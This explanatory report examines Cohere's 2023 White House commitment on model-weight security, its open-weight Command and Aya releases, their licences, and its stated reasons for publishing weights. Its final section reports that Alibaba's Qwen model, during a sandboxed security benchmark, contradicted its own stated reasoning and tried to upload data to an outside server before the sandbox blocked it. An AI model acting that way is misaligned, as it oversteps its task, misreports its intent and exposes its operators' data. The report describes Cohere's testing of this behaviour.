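# Cohere's 2023 pledge to protect model weights and its open-weight Command R and Aya releases

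## What Cohere promised about model weights in 2023

Cohere is a Canadian company, founded in 2019, that builds large language models (AI systems that read and write text) and sells them to businesses rather than the public. Customers use the models over the internet or run them on their own machines. In *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), a written submission to American senators, Cohere presented on-premise installation as a selling point and stressed that it trains all its models in-house. In September 2023 it joined a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, including one on protecting model weights. The following year it put the weights of several models online for anyone to download. Whether those releases are consistent with the pledge depends largely on the pledge's wording.

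Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training starts from billions of more or less random numbers. The developer runs text through the model, measures how badly it predicts the next word, nudges every number to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The final numbers hold most of what the developer paid for. In the fact sheet that announced Cohere's pledge, the White House called weights "the most essential part of an AI system".

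Model weights are also easy to carry off. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the developer can filter requests, keep logs and close the account. Someone who holds the weights can run the model without these controls, and can train it further, for instance so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer cannot get the file back. In 2023 the worry was partly about foreign states. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the White House's provision on weights came after Google had privately told lawmakers that its work was becoming vulnerable to China.

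### The signing

Seven companies made the commitments first, on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Biden administration brought in eight more on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which examines how all sixteen companies followed up.

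Cohere's president, Martin Kon, attended the September event. He said the company was pleased to join, and he welcomed the White House's attention to the "unique challenges, risks and opportunities" of AI for businesses. He also hoped to work with the White House and Congress on behalf of companies that want to protect sensitive data, among others.

Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, gave an interview within days of the signing, published as Axios' *Cohere CEO good regulation will make for better business* (2023). Asked what the commitments really meant, Gomez mostly praised their timing, saying that this time government was acting before the technology had spread widely. He wanted data privacy for business customers, so that models would not pick up an organisation's confidential information and leak it. He said that what bad actors could do with openly available models was "very real",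 but that much of that discussion distracted from likelier harms such as misinformation and mass phishing. Both executives spoke about customers' data, but neither mentioned the security of Cohere's own weights in these remarks.

### Commitment 3, clause by clause

Cohere signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a document of about three pages with eight numbered commitments. The third consists of a one-line title, which commits companies to investing in safeguards "to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights", and three sentences of text.

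Signers agree to treat the unreleased weights of the models in scope as "core intellectual property for their business" and to protect them, especially against hackers and insiders. This is a small burden for a company like Cohere, because a developer that makes its money by selling access to its models already has a strong reason to guard them.

They also agree to limit access to "those whose job function requires it". The company decides which jobs require access, and many employees at an AI developer may qualify, since the people who train, test and compress models usually work on the weights directly.

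The pledge also calls for a "robust insider threat detection program", meaning some system for noticing when an employee or contractor tries to copy the weights. The standard is whatever protection the company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". A firm that guards its other secrets badly could therefore meet the standard with a bad programme, although the word "robust" implies that the programme should be a good one.

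Finally, signers must store and work on the weights somewhere "appropriately secure" to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". This means a release the developer did not decide on: a theft, a leak, or a mistake such as uploading the wrong file. The commitment does not require signers to eliminate the risk or meet a technical standard. For Cohere, "unsanctioned" is the most important word in the commitment, because it implies that a company may also sanction a release, and nothing in the three sentences requires a signer to keep its weights private.

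Wang and colleagues had to turn this wording into yes-or-no tests, and they found that the commitments as a whole gave too few criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Two of them independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of 480 judgments. Wang and colleagues identify the ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement.

The title of commitment 3 is also ambiguous. "Proprietary and unreleased model weights" could mean weights that are both proprietary and unreleased, or it could mean all proprietary weights and all unreleased ones. On the first reading, the duty to protect weights ends once the company publishes them. On the second, it would also cover published weights in which the company keeps its rights, including most of Cohere's 2024 releases, which came under a non-commercial licence. But nobody could carry out that wider duty, because cybersecurity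 cannot protect a file that anyone may download. The body of the commitment also supports the narrower reading, since it refers only to "unreleased AI model weights".

The difference has practical consequences in one case, when Cohere installs a model in a customer's data centre, such as a bank's, and the weights leave Cohere's own systems without becoming public. The commitment does not define "release". If "unreleased" means that the public cannot get the weights, as seems natural, they are still unreleased, and the clauses on access and secure storage should still apply on the customer's premises. If delivery to a customer counts as a release, only the wider reading of the title would still cover them. This was a side issue for most of the signers, but private installation was central to Cohere's business.

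### Which models the pledge covers

Commitment 3 applies to "models in scope", and the White House changed the scope between July and September. The July version, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits commitments that mention particular models to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September version instead compares models with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

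The text of commitment 3 is identical in both versions, so for weight security only the scope rule changed. The change was large for a company of Cohere's size. A developer whose models trailed GPT-4 could have signed under the July rule with no models in scope, and stayed in that position for years, whereas the September rule covers its next flagship however it compares with OpenAI's. The White House gave no reason in either document, but the likely one is that most of the September signers were not at the frontier, and the July rule would have committed them to almost nothing about particular models.

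The September rule is harder for outsiders to check than the July one. The July rule used a list of products that anyone could try as its benchmark, while the September rule uses the best model a company has "produced", which may be one it has never shown to anyone. Neither version includes a way to measure "overall more powerful".

Cohere's pledge to the White House also left out the model it was selling when it signed. The pledge covered only models more powerful than Cohere's best model of September 2023, so it excluded that model, presumably the company's most valuable at the time, and everything weaker. Cohere still had commercial reasons to guard those weights.

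The meaning of "current" is unclear. It may refer to the day of signing, in which case the pledge permanently covers every later model stronger than Cohere's best model on 12 September 2023. Or the threshold may change over time, so that the comparison at any later date is with the company's best model at that date.

Suppose a company's best model is A when it signs. A year later it produces B, which is much stronger, and then C, a smaller model that beats A but not B. If the bar stays fixed at A, both B and C are in scope. If the bar moves up to each new best model, C is never in scope, and B drops out once it is produced because it cannot exceed itself. Taken literally, the moving bar therefore covers only models still in development. If "produced" means "launched", a new flagship stays in scope until the company brings it to market, which would at least suit a commitment about unreleased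 weights.

The fixed bar seems the better reading, because it keeps the pledge's meaning stable and doesn't let a company shrink its duties by training a bigger model. The text doesn't settle the question, however. Wang and colleagues scored each company on its flagship model as of 31 December 2024 because the September version focuses on the "most advanced model", though they acknowledged that other models might also be in scope. Their choice is consistent with a fixed bar but not with a moving one, under which a model must exceed the flagship to be covered. The question matters for Cohere because the models it published in 2024 varied in size and strength.

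### Release "only when intended"

The White House issued a fact sheet alongside the text, and its summary of commitment 3 goes further than the text does. In it the companies "agree that it is vital" that model weights "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The White House's July fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, already had both conditions, so they were not added for Cohere.

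A company that publishes weights on purpose automatically meets the condition about intention. That condition excludes thefts and accidents, which the signed text already covers. The condition about security risks is the only one that limits deliberate publication, and it is weak. The company must consider the risks, but it need not write down its reasoning or show it to anyone, and it can release the weights even if it concludes that doing so is quite dangerous.

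In commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), published three days after the July signing, Tim Fist argued that developers should probably face limits on how widely they can distribute a model that could endanger national security. The companies agreed to no such limit, and their closest commitments cover testing and reporting. Under commitment 1, companies develop a testing regime for "all major public releases of new models within scope", with attention to biological, chemical and cyber risks where these are relevant to the model. Under commitment 6, they publish reports on significant new releases, including the safety evaluations they ran. A company that did both for a model whose weights it was about to publish could fairly claim to have considered the security risks.

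The fact sheet is the White House's summary, not the document the companies signed, and "agree that it is vital" is softer than "commit". But the fact sheet contains no scope rule, so its two conditions arguably apply to any weights, including those of models too weak to be in scope. Cohere would also find it hard to disown the fact sheet, because it linked to it when it told senators in October 2023 that it had signed the White House's "Updated Voluntary Commitments".

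### How binding it is

The commitments are voluntary, and Wang and colleagues point out that they came with no penalty for falling short and no mechanism for monitoring compliance. Only commitment 6 requires public reporting, and its list of contents (capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing) does not include weight security. A signer could therefore publish nothing about commitment 3, which covers weight security, whether or not it was keeping it. There is a decent argument for some of that silence, since a detailed account of how a company guards its weights would help a thief. In its March 2025 comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan, Cohere (2025) asked the government to avoid "compulsory sharing or public disclosure of trade secrets".

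The pledge has no end date, but companies "intend" it to remain in effect until "regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". In September 2023 the White House described the commitments as a bridge to government action and was already preparing an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Wang and colleagues note that the revocation did not undo the companies' separate commitments.

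The US government has since added two voluntary arrangements. In August 2026 leading AI companies agreed to a framework under which they may give the government a frontier model for up to 30 days before release. The administration has not published the framework, which appears to leave out open-weight models (those the public can download), according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, but not Cohere, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement and that Trump still opposed federal legislation. Neither arrangement appears to replace the 2023 commitments, and neither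 is a regulation, so by its own terms Cohere's pledge still seems to be in effect in the United States.

Cohere repeated the pledge in May 2024, when it was one of sixteen companies to sign the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which contain the same ambiguous phrase, "proprietary and unreleased model weights". It also committed to signing the European Union's AI Code of Practice, which, as thezvi observed in *The Week in AI Governance*, has an enforcement mechanism, unlike the White House pledge. The White House never specified whose regulations would end the 2023 commitments. If European rules count, Cohere could argue that its American pledge has lapsed or soon will. But Cohere made that pledge to the White House to advance a "legal and policy regime", which more naturally means an American one.

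## The weights Cohere released and what their licences allow

Five months after it joined the White House commitments, Cohere released the weights of its Aya 101 model for anyone to download. It has published weights regularly since then, mostly through its research arm, Cohere For AI, later renamed Cohere Labs. The files are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Each model has a page there, known as a model card, with its size, licence and instructions for use.

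The table lists the main releases up to December 2026. The sizes and licences come from the model cards and, for most of the 2026 models, from the release notes in Cohere's *Open Models and Regional Serving in Model Vault*. "Policy" means that downloaders must also accept Cohere's acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden uses.

| Date | Model | Size (billions of weights) | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
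| 13 February 2024 | Aya 101 | 13 | Apache 2.0 |
| March 2024 | Command R | 35 | CC-BY-NC 4.0, policy |
| 4 April 2024 | Command R+ | 104 | CC-BY-NC 4.0, policy |
| May 2024 | Aya 23 | 8 and 35 | CC-BY-NC 4.0, policy |
| August 2024 | Command R, updated | 32 | CC-BY-NC 4.0, policy |
| August 2024 | Command R+, updated | 104 | CC-BY-NC 4.0, policy |
| October 2024 | Aya Expanse | 8 and 32 | CC-BY-NC 4.0, policy |
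| March 2025 | Command A | 111 | CC-BY-NC 4.0, policy |
| 26 March 2026 | Cohere Transcribe (speech to text) | 2 | Apache 2.0 |
| 20 May 2026 | Command A+ | 218 | Apache 2.0 |
| 9 June 2026 | North Mini Code | 30 | Apache 2.0 |
| 7 July 2026 | Cohere Transcribe Arabic | 2 | Apache 2.0 |
| After 27 August 2026 | North Small Translate | 218 | CC-BY-NC 4.0 |

Command A+ and the two North models use only some of their weights for each word they produce. Command A+ uses 25 billion of its 218 billion weights per word, so it runs faster than a model of the same size that uses all of them, but anyone running it still needs all 218 billion.

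From March 2024 to March 2025, every release in the table came under CC-BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets people share and change a work with credit, but not use it commercially. Variants such as Aya Vision, which can read images, had the same terms. Cohere has not loosened the old licences. The current card for Command R+, Cohere Labs' *c4ai-command-r-plus*, still lists CC-BY-NC. Cohere also doesn't use Apache 2.0 for everything new, since it returned to non-commercial terms for North Small Translate, a translation model. That model has the same total and active size as Command A+, so Cohere probably built it from there.

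### How a download works

To get one of the non-commercial models, a visitor logs in to Hugging Face and fills in a form. For a compressed version of Command R+, Cohere asks for a name, an affiliation and a country, and includes a box to tick that reads "I agree to use this model for non-commercial use ONLY". The country menu includes Iran, North Korea and Russia. By submitting the form, the visitor accepts the licence and agrees to receive emails about Cohere's research and products.

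The visitor then receives a complete copy of the weights, which for the larger Aya Expanse model is fourteen files totalling about 65 gigabytes. On the page for Command R, Cohere Labs describes the files as "publicly accessible" to anyone who accepts the conditions, which suggests that nobody at Cohere reviews the requests. The form doesn't ask for proof of identity either.

Whether a model has the form doesn't depend on its licence. Cohere Labs' listing *Cohere Transcribe* shows the form, although the model is under Apache 2.0, while the pages for Aya 101 and Command A+ show none. An early copy of the Command R+ page, Cohere For AI's *Model Card for C4AI Command R+*, shows no form either, so Cohere may have added it after the launch.

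Cohere attached an addendum to the standard Creative Commons text, which makes the permission conditional on following the acceptable use policy. In that policy, Cohere Labs requires users to obey all applicable laws and forbids them to use the models, or let others use them, for:

- violence, threats, hate speech, self-harm or harassment
- sexual exploitation or abuse, particularly of children
- collecting, disclosing or inferring sensitive personal information without legal authority or the necessary consent
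- fraud and deception, including phishing, fake reviews, deepfakes, deliberate misinformation and passing off the model's text as human work
- generating synthetic data for commercial purposes

Synthetic data is text generated by one model that developers can use to train another. A company therefore may not use Command R+ to write training examples for its own commercial model, even if its product doesn't include Command R+. This restriction is the only one on the list that mainly protects Cohere's business.

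The policy doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks, although the White House commitments single out biological, chemical and cyber risks for testing. The general duty to obey the law would cover most such uses.

The addendum cites the policy by its web address, and Cohere can edit that page. The licence is irrevocable, so it is unclear whether a new prohibition would bind someone who had already downloaded the weights, though the policy's wording has hardly changed since 2024.

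### Who needs a paid licence

The licence defines non-commercial use as use "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Because this definition depends on the purpose of the use and not the type of organisation, a company's use can qualify as non-commercial, and a university's use does not automatically qualify.

Command R's licence would allow a university lab to train the model further on Ukrainian legal texts and publish the new weights, provided the purpose is non-commercial. The lab would have to credit Cohere, keep the copyright notices, link to the licence and indicate that it changed the model. It could choose a licence for its own contribution, but it could not waive Cohere's rights. If it labelled the whole model Apache 2.0, a company that used the model commercially would still breach Cohere's terms.

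The lab doesn't need a paid licence. This kind of work is common, and Hugging Face lists five fine-tuned versions of Command R and fourteen compressed ones. The lab could breach the licence if it used the model to generate training data for a corporate sponsor.

A bank that runs Command R+ on its own servers to help staff summarise documents needs a paid licence, even if it doesn't sell the model or show it to customers. The bank wants its staff to work faster because that makes it more profitable, which is a commercial advantage in the ordinary sense. The news site VentureBeat reported that commercial users of Command R and Command R+ had to buy a separate enterprise licence or use Cohere's hosted service. The Decoder's *Cohere unveils Command A Reasoning, a model for enterprise research and workflows* reported similar terms for that 2025 model, which commercial users had to contact Cohere's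 sales team to use.

A start-up that sells a chatbot built on Command R+ clearly needs a paid licence or an account with Cohere's hosted service, because it charges for what the model does. It would probably still need one of these if it gave the chatbot away in the hope of attracting investors or paying subscribers later, because the purpose would still be commercial advantage.

The difficult cases depend on the meaning of "primarily". A bank that tests Command R+ for a week before deciding whether to buy a licence has a commercial motive, but Cohere is unlikely to want to discourage such tests. If the bank's research team publishes a paper on the model's errors, the use is probably non-commercial, even if the bank also learns something useful. A public hospital that uses the model to write discharge letters saves money but doesn't seek a profit, and lawyers could argue about whether that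 saving is a "commercial advantage".

The tick-box makes this worse, because "non-commercial use ONLY" is stricter than the licence's "not primarily" commercial. Someone with mixed motives could comply with the licence and still break the promise on the form.

The licence doesn't require users to do research. A hobbyist may run one of these models at home for fun, as long as the use stays within the policy. Cohere's description of the models as "research releases" can therefore also mislead. On the day Command R+ came out, the programmer Simon Willison summarised its terms in *llm-command-r* as "non commercial/research only".

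### What a licence cannot do

If a bank runs Command R+ without paying, its permission ends automatically and Cohere has grounds to sue. The permission returns if the bank corrects the breach within 30 days of discovering it, although Cohere can still seek compensation for the breach. This is a serious threat to a bank, which has auditors, a legal department and money to lose, but much less of a threat to an anonymous person running the model on a rented server. Cohere has no technical means of detecting the use, and the file works just as well after the permission ends.

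Even a claim against a known user might fail. The licence covers copyright and similar rights, and it is disputed whether copyright protects model weights, which a computer calculates during training. The licence imposes no conditions on anything people could lawfully do without permission. If a court ruled that copyright did not protect weights, Cohere would probably have to rely on contract law. A contract would bind people who had accepted the form, but perhaps not someone who got the files elsewhere.

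The weights are easy to get elsewhere. A Hugging Face user, adamo1139, posted a complete copy of the larger Aya Expanse model that can be downloaded without filling in a form (*aya-expanse-32b-ungated*), apparently around the time Cohere released it. Another account, SillyTilly, did the same with the updated Command R (*c4ai-command-r-08-2024*). Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, downloads the larger Aya 23 model with a single typed command. Ollama's page for the model, *aya:35b*, lists a compressed file of only 20 gigabytes and a download count of about a million.

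These copies carry the non-commercial licence and appear to be legal. The licence lets anyone share the weights for non-commercial purposes, and people who do so may not add terms or technical locks that restrict the next recipient. Cohere collects names on its own download page, but its list of who has the weights can't be complete because others may share the same files without collecting names.

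Licence errors can also appear as models spread. Another Hugging Face page, Jiaao's *Aya Expanse 32B*, wrongly lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0. A start-up that relied on this page could in good faith build a paid product without Cohere's permission.

Cohere also cannot take back a release. It can stop distributing the weights at any time, but under the licence this doesn't end the rights of people who already have them. On 4 April 2026 Cohere retired the smaller Aya Expanse and Aya Vision models from its hosted service, where requests to them now fail, but people who had downloaded the weights could keep using them. If researchers found that a released model was dangerous, Cohere could withdraw it from its own customers but not from anyone with a copy.

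### What Cohere kept back

For Command R, Cohere published only the finished checkpoint, the copy of the weights saved at the end of training. Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. They first pretrain the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents, then fine-tune it on examples and human preferences so that it follows instructions and refuses some requests.

The European Open Source AI Index, supported by the Dutch Research Council, checks models against fourteen criteria of openness. According to its *Command-R* entry, Cohere released no training code and no checkpoint from before fine-tuning. It also did not properly document the pretraining data, giving little more than a name, "coheretext-filtered", and a size of 200 gigabytes. Cohere has explained more about some later models, and it published a technical report on Command A.

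Researchers need the missing checkpoint to measure what fine-tuning changed, since they have to compare the weights from before and after. It also matters to developers who would rather shape a model's behaviour from the start than work around Cohere's choices. Without the pretraining data, outsiders can run and alter Command R but cannot rebuild it, and they cannot check whether it was trained on copyrighted books, private information or the questions later used to test it.

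Cohere was more open with Aya 101. Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya 101* lists all five sources of fine-tuning data. Disclosure was easier because Cohere For AI fine-tuned mT5, which Google had already published, and so had no pretraining secrets of its own to protect.

Cohere also has models whose weights it does not publish. In 2026 it launched Parse, which converts documents into structured text, and new versions of its search models, Embed and Rerank. Cohere offers these through hosted services or private installation, and its release notes list no public download.

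### Apache 2.0 and the "open source" label

Apache 2.0 lets anyone use, change and redistribute the weights, including for profit, as long as they keep the licence and copyright notices and mark any files they have changed. It also grants rights to relevant patents, which CC-BY-NC expressly excludes. The bank and the start-up could both switch to Command A+ without paying or notifying Cohere.

Downloaders would also escape Cohere's acceptable use policy. The company's documentation, *Command A+*, applies a usage policy to customers who run the model through Cohere, but lists only Apache 2.0 for the download. The law still applies to downloaders, but Cohere has given up its contractual right to object if they use the model to write fake reviews, for example.

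"Open source" usually means that a licence meets the Open Source Initiative's definition, which doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular fields of use, such as business. CC-BY-NC fails because it excludes commercial use. Cohere's acceptable use policy would also fail on its own, because it bans a list of purposes. Command R and the other non-commercial models therefore have open weights but are not open source. Cohere generally calls them "open weights" or research releases in its model cards, and reserves "open source" for models under Apache 2.0.

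Calling Command A+ open source is more debatable. Its licence is open-source, but the OSAI Index's criteria include whether approved licences cover the whole project, including the data and the training code, and Cohere's card for Command A+ provides neither. People who use "open source" to mean freedom to use and modify the model will accept the label, but those who expect to inspect how it was made, as they can with ordinary open-source software, have good reason not to. "Open weights under an open-source licence" is a more accurate description.

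Command A+ was the first of the Command models, Cohere's main line of language models for businesses, to come out under Apache 2.0, but it was not Cohere's first release under that licence. VentureBeat, citing a post by Gomez, wrongly called the licence "a first for the company". Willison (2024), in *Aya*, had noted more than two years earlier that both Aya 101 and its training data were under Apache 2.0. One could discount Aya 101 because it came from the research arm and started from Google's model, but Cohere (2026) also announced Cohere Transcribe under the same licence on 26 March 2026, eight weeks before Command A+, and said it had trained that model from scratch.

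## Why Cohere released weights and later loosened the licence

In 2024 Cohere presented its open weights mainly as a service to researchers. When it released Command A+ in 2026, it mostly cited governments and companies that want to control their own AI. Both arguments have some merit, but they also suit Cohere's business, and neither fully explains the licence Cohere chose at the time.

### Access for researchers

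In a spring 2024 newsletter, Cohere For AI presented the release of Command R as a way to narrow a "growing gap in access to frontier technology", so that outsiders could do basic research and check models for safety.

Universities can rarely afford to train a model as large as Command R, so their researchers depend on companies for access. If a company offers a model only over the internet, researchers can send it questions and read the answers, but the company may change or withdraw the model during a study. Researchers who have the weights keep a fixed copy. They can also trace the calculations inside the model and test how easily further training removes its refusals, as a safety auditor would want to do.

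In his post *Command R+* (2024), Cohere researcher Sebastian Ruder called the model the first close to GPT-4's performance that was available for research use. Command R+ was then the top open-weights model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

The access was incomplete, though, because Cohere released Command R's weights but not its training data. That year the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, asked for comments on models with widely available weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research institute, argued that open models let people study a model's internal behaviour and examine its training data for signs of danger, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. Command R's release allowed only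 the first kind of study.

For the Aya models, Cohere For AI emphasised language. The 2024 paper that introduced Aya 101 argued that progress had centred on a handful of languages with plenty of data, and offered a model covering 101 languages to broaden access. Cohere For AI also raised a safety concern in its newsletter, complaining that work on reducing toxic output had focused exclusively on English and announcing a study of the problem in nine languages.

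Public weights let speakers of a language that no company finds profitable improve the model themselves. That is a good reason to release weights, even though a company can serve many languages without doing so. This reason is weaker when the licence is non-commercial. A small firm could build a paid product on Aya 101, but it would need Cohere's permission to build one on Aya Expanse.

It is harder to show that the weights led to useful safety audits. Cohere still uses the argument, quoting its employee Madeline Smith in a December 2026 post as saying that open release enables "independent scrutiny of AI systems". But the post's opening examples, a researcher who mapped metaphors in poetry and a grant for a tool that helps frontline workers find housing and food services, aren't audits. Chatbot Arena provided outside testing, but its visitors judged only the quality of the answers and didn't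 need the weights. The best example of what an auditor can do with public weights may be Cohere's own test of a Chinese model in October 2026, described below.

### Free to try, paid to use

Command R was also a commercial product. In its launch note, Cohere aimed the model at "large-scale production workloads" and said it would help companies "move beyond proof of concept, and into production". It also offered the weights "for research and evaluation". "Evaluation" could mean a scientific test, but in a pitch to companies it more naturally means trying a product before buying it.

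Ruder invited companies that wanted to host or fine-tune Command R+ commercially to get in touch, and promised that Cohere would find terms that worked for them. In *License*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, users asked for Apache or another permissive licence. Cohere replied that it wanted researchers and developers to experiment and build, "but specifically for non-commercial purposes". In another thread, mrfakename's *Question*, a user asked whether a company that couldn't host a model could still use its outputs commercially. Cohere Labs answered that the restriction covered both hosting and outputs, and gave its sales address for anyone who wanted an exception.

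One commercial explanation is that the free weights were a sort of extended trial. A developer downloads Command R at home, likes it and recommends it at work, and the employer then has to pay. Cohere has said that businesses must pay, but it is an inference that it released the weights to find paying customers. Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst came fairly close to confirming this in 2026. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* that Frosst said on a podcast that Cohere releases open models partly to put them in consumers' hands, since it mainly sells to enterprises. That would widen the models' reach, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to sales.

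The 2024 releases probably served both to give researchers access and to attract customers. Research access alone doesn't explain why a start-up had to pay for the same weights that a university got for free. The obvious explanation is that Cohere wanted to protect its income. That is a legitimate motive, since a company that gave away its main product would have had more trouble paying for the next one.

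### Cohere's position in Washington

In its March 2025 comments on the AI Action Plan, Cohere asked that government contracting and public policy not "unfairly support open or closed source over the other". It did not campaign for open weights, although it released the weights of Command A that same month. Neutrality suited Cohere because it published the weights of some models and withheld those of others.

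Cohere also proposed that regulators consider how a developer distributes a model, including whether it is "freely available" or under "controlled distribution". This implies that public release can change a model's risks. But elsewhere in the same comments, Cohere played down those risks by complaining that policy debates had focused on speculative dangers from broadly available consumer models.

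It is unclear whether Cohere took part in the 2024 NTIA consultation, which drew 362 comments. The Open Source Initiative published a selection that includes comments from five other signatories of the White House commitments (Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Stability AI) but none from Cohere. The selection covers only a small part of the total, so Cohere may still have commented.

### Sovereign AI

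Cohere presented Command A+ at its release as a model for "sovereign" AI, by which it means AI systems that governments and companies run and control themselves. Cohere (2026) said customers could run the model in a private cloud, on their own premises or on machines with no outside connection. In the announcement, Frosst said organisations should "own their intelligence layer instead of renting it".

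The term is slippery. Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, observed that some people use it for control over data, others for the ability to train a frontier model from scratch, and others merely for keeping sensitive information inside a country's borders. Cohere's chief executive has a more demanding definition than the last of these. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice*, proposed three tests:

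- The customer can adapt the model and decides when to update it.
- The system runs inside the country, and no outside company can get into it remotely.
- The customer can move the system elsewhere and keep it running if the provider's services shut down.

According to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign access to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew them for everyone. The ban was temporary, but a hospital or ministry that relied on those models would have lost them through no fault of its own. Cohere had released Command A+ weeks earlier, so the ban can't explain that decision, but it shows that the risk of losing access was real.

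It was also good for business. Cohere reported a "huge number" of enquiries after the ban. Its chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, told Bloomberg that customers wanted control over a predictable set of technologies, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*. In April 2026 Cohere had also announced a deal to acquire the German company Aleph Alpha, and it promoted the September agreement as creating "the first transatlantic sovereign AI solution". Cohere may well sincerely believe in sovereignty, but it also uses sovereignty as its sales pitch.

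### Frosst and the open letter

VentureBeat reported that Gomez credited Frosst with championing the decision to release Command A+ under Apache 2.0. When arguing for sovereignty, Gomez mostly talks about the danger of depending on a single supplier, while Frosst's case is more political. On the day of the release, Frosst wrote that the internet and mobile phones had turned into "mostly disempowering tech", and said in a video that AI would empower people only if they owned it, which required open source. BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reports both remarks.

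In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an open letter supporting open-weight models. It started with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir, and had more than 50 by the time Cohere announced that it had signed, McLauchlan reported. Frosst said, "This tech needs to be controlled by the people who use it", and added that otherwise it would be another form of control by a technology oligarchy. Frosst gave this as the reason Cohere released open-weight and open-source models, and said the company would keep doing so.

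The letter goes further than Cohere's neutral position of 2025, though it doesn't flatly contradict it. The signatories opposed restrictions on open models and wanted targeted legal and commercial measures against the misuse of American models, including training a rival model on their outputs. The letter is also an odd fit for Cohere because the signatories argued for openness as a way to strengthen the American AI economy, while Cohere tells customers not to depend on America.

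Frosst's argument also depends on who "the people who use it" are, and they include anyone with the hardware, whatever their purpose. Romanska (2026), in *Cohere co-founder Nick Frosst on sovereign AI and building the future*, reports a partial answer that Frosst gave in June 2026 at a school on AI safety. "Models should do what they're told in the preamble", Frosst said, meaning the instructions written by whoever deploys the model. For example, a business might want to block hacking, while a national security agency might need that capability to test its own defences.

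This makes sense for customers Cohere has chosen to supply. But when the weights are public, a criminal can also write the preamble, and it becomes a problem that the model follows it faithfully. People can misuse a model even if Frosst is right that scenarios in which AI escapes human control are unrealistic.

### Whether private installation would be enough

Cohere didn't need to publish Command A+ to let customers run it themselves. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere already delivered models to customers' own data centres, including some without an internet connection, where Cohere had no remote access and couldn't revoke the service. Such an installation could pass all three of Gomez's tests, which don't include public weights, if the contract lets the customer adapt and keep the model.

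Public weights under Apache 2.0 mainly add legal security. A customer with a private installation may depend on a contract that expires, even if Cohere can't physically switch the model off. Under Apache 2.0, the customer can keep using the model if Cohere raises its prices, goes bankrupt or is ordered by a government to stop serving the customer's country, and can hire another company to maintain it. Governments that can't afford an enterprise contract can also use the model.

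These are real advantages, especially for a country that worries about sanctions or a change of government elsewhere. But they don't extend to future versions, which Cohere could decide not to release, and the country would still need chips and electricity. Sovereignty is therefore a decent reason for choosing Apache 2.0, but most of what Cohere means by sovereignty was available without that licence.

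Competition probably mattered as well. By May 2026 a business that wanted to run its own model could get a strong Chinese one for free. VentureBeat judged that Command A+ competed well in mathematics but trailed the latest models from DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax on complex coding tasks and general intelligence. Under a non-commercial licence, many potential users would have gone elsewhere. Cohere could give up some licence fees and still sell hosting and North, its AI platform for businesses, to the people who adopted the model.

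Cohere hasn't given this as its reason, but its later behaviour is consistent with it. Only weeks after Frosst's statement about user control, Cohere returned to a non-commercial licence for North Small Translate. This didn't break Frosst's promise of "open-weight and open-source models", but his argument that people must control the technology they use seems to apply to translation too. Cohere seems to choose licences model by model, with revenue as one consideration.

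### Other developers' open weights

In October 2026 Cohere warned customers about Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cohere had tested it on a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The model had to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, it inspected the machine and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage server in Beijing, although it had just indicated in its written reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, blocked the attempt, so no data leaked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*.

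Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000, and the model wrote a correct rule when Cohere ran the same prompt again. Cohere pointed out that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could still produce up to 100 such calls. To find the trigger, Cohere gave the model the beginning of its own command and sampled hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model tried to contact an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Because the model had been given the start of the command, these percentages don't measure how often it would do this unprompted.

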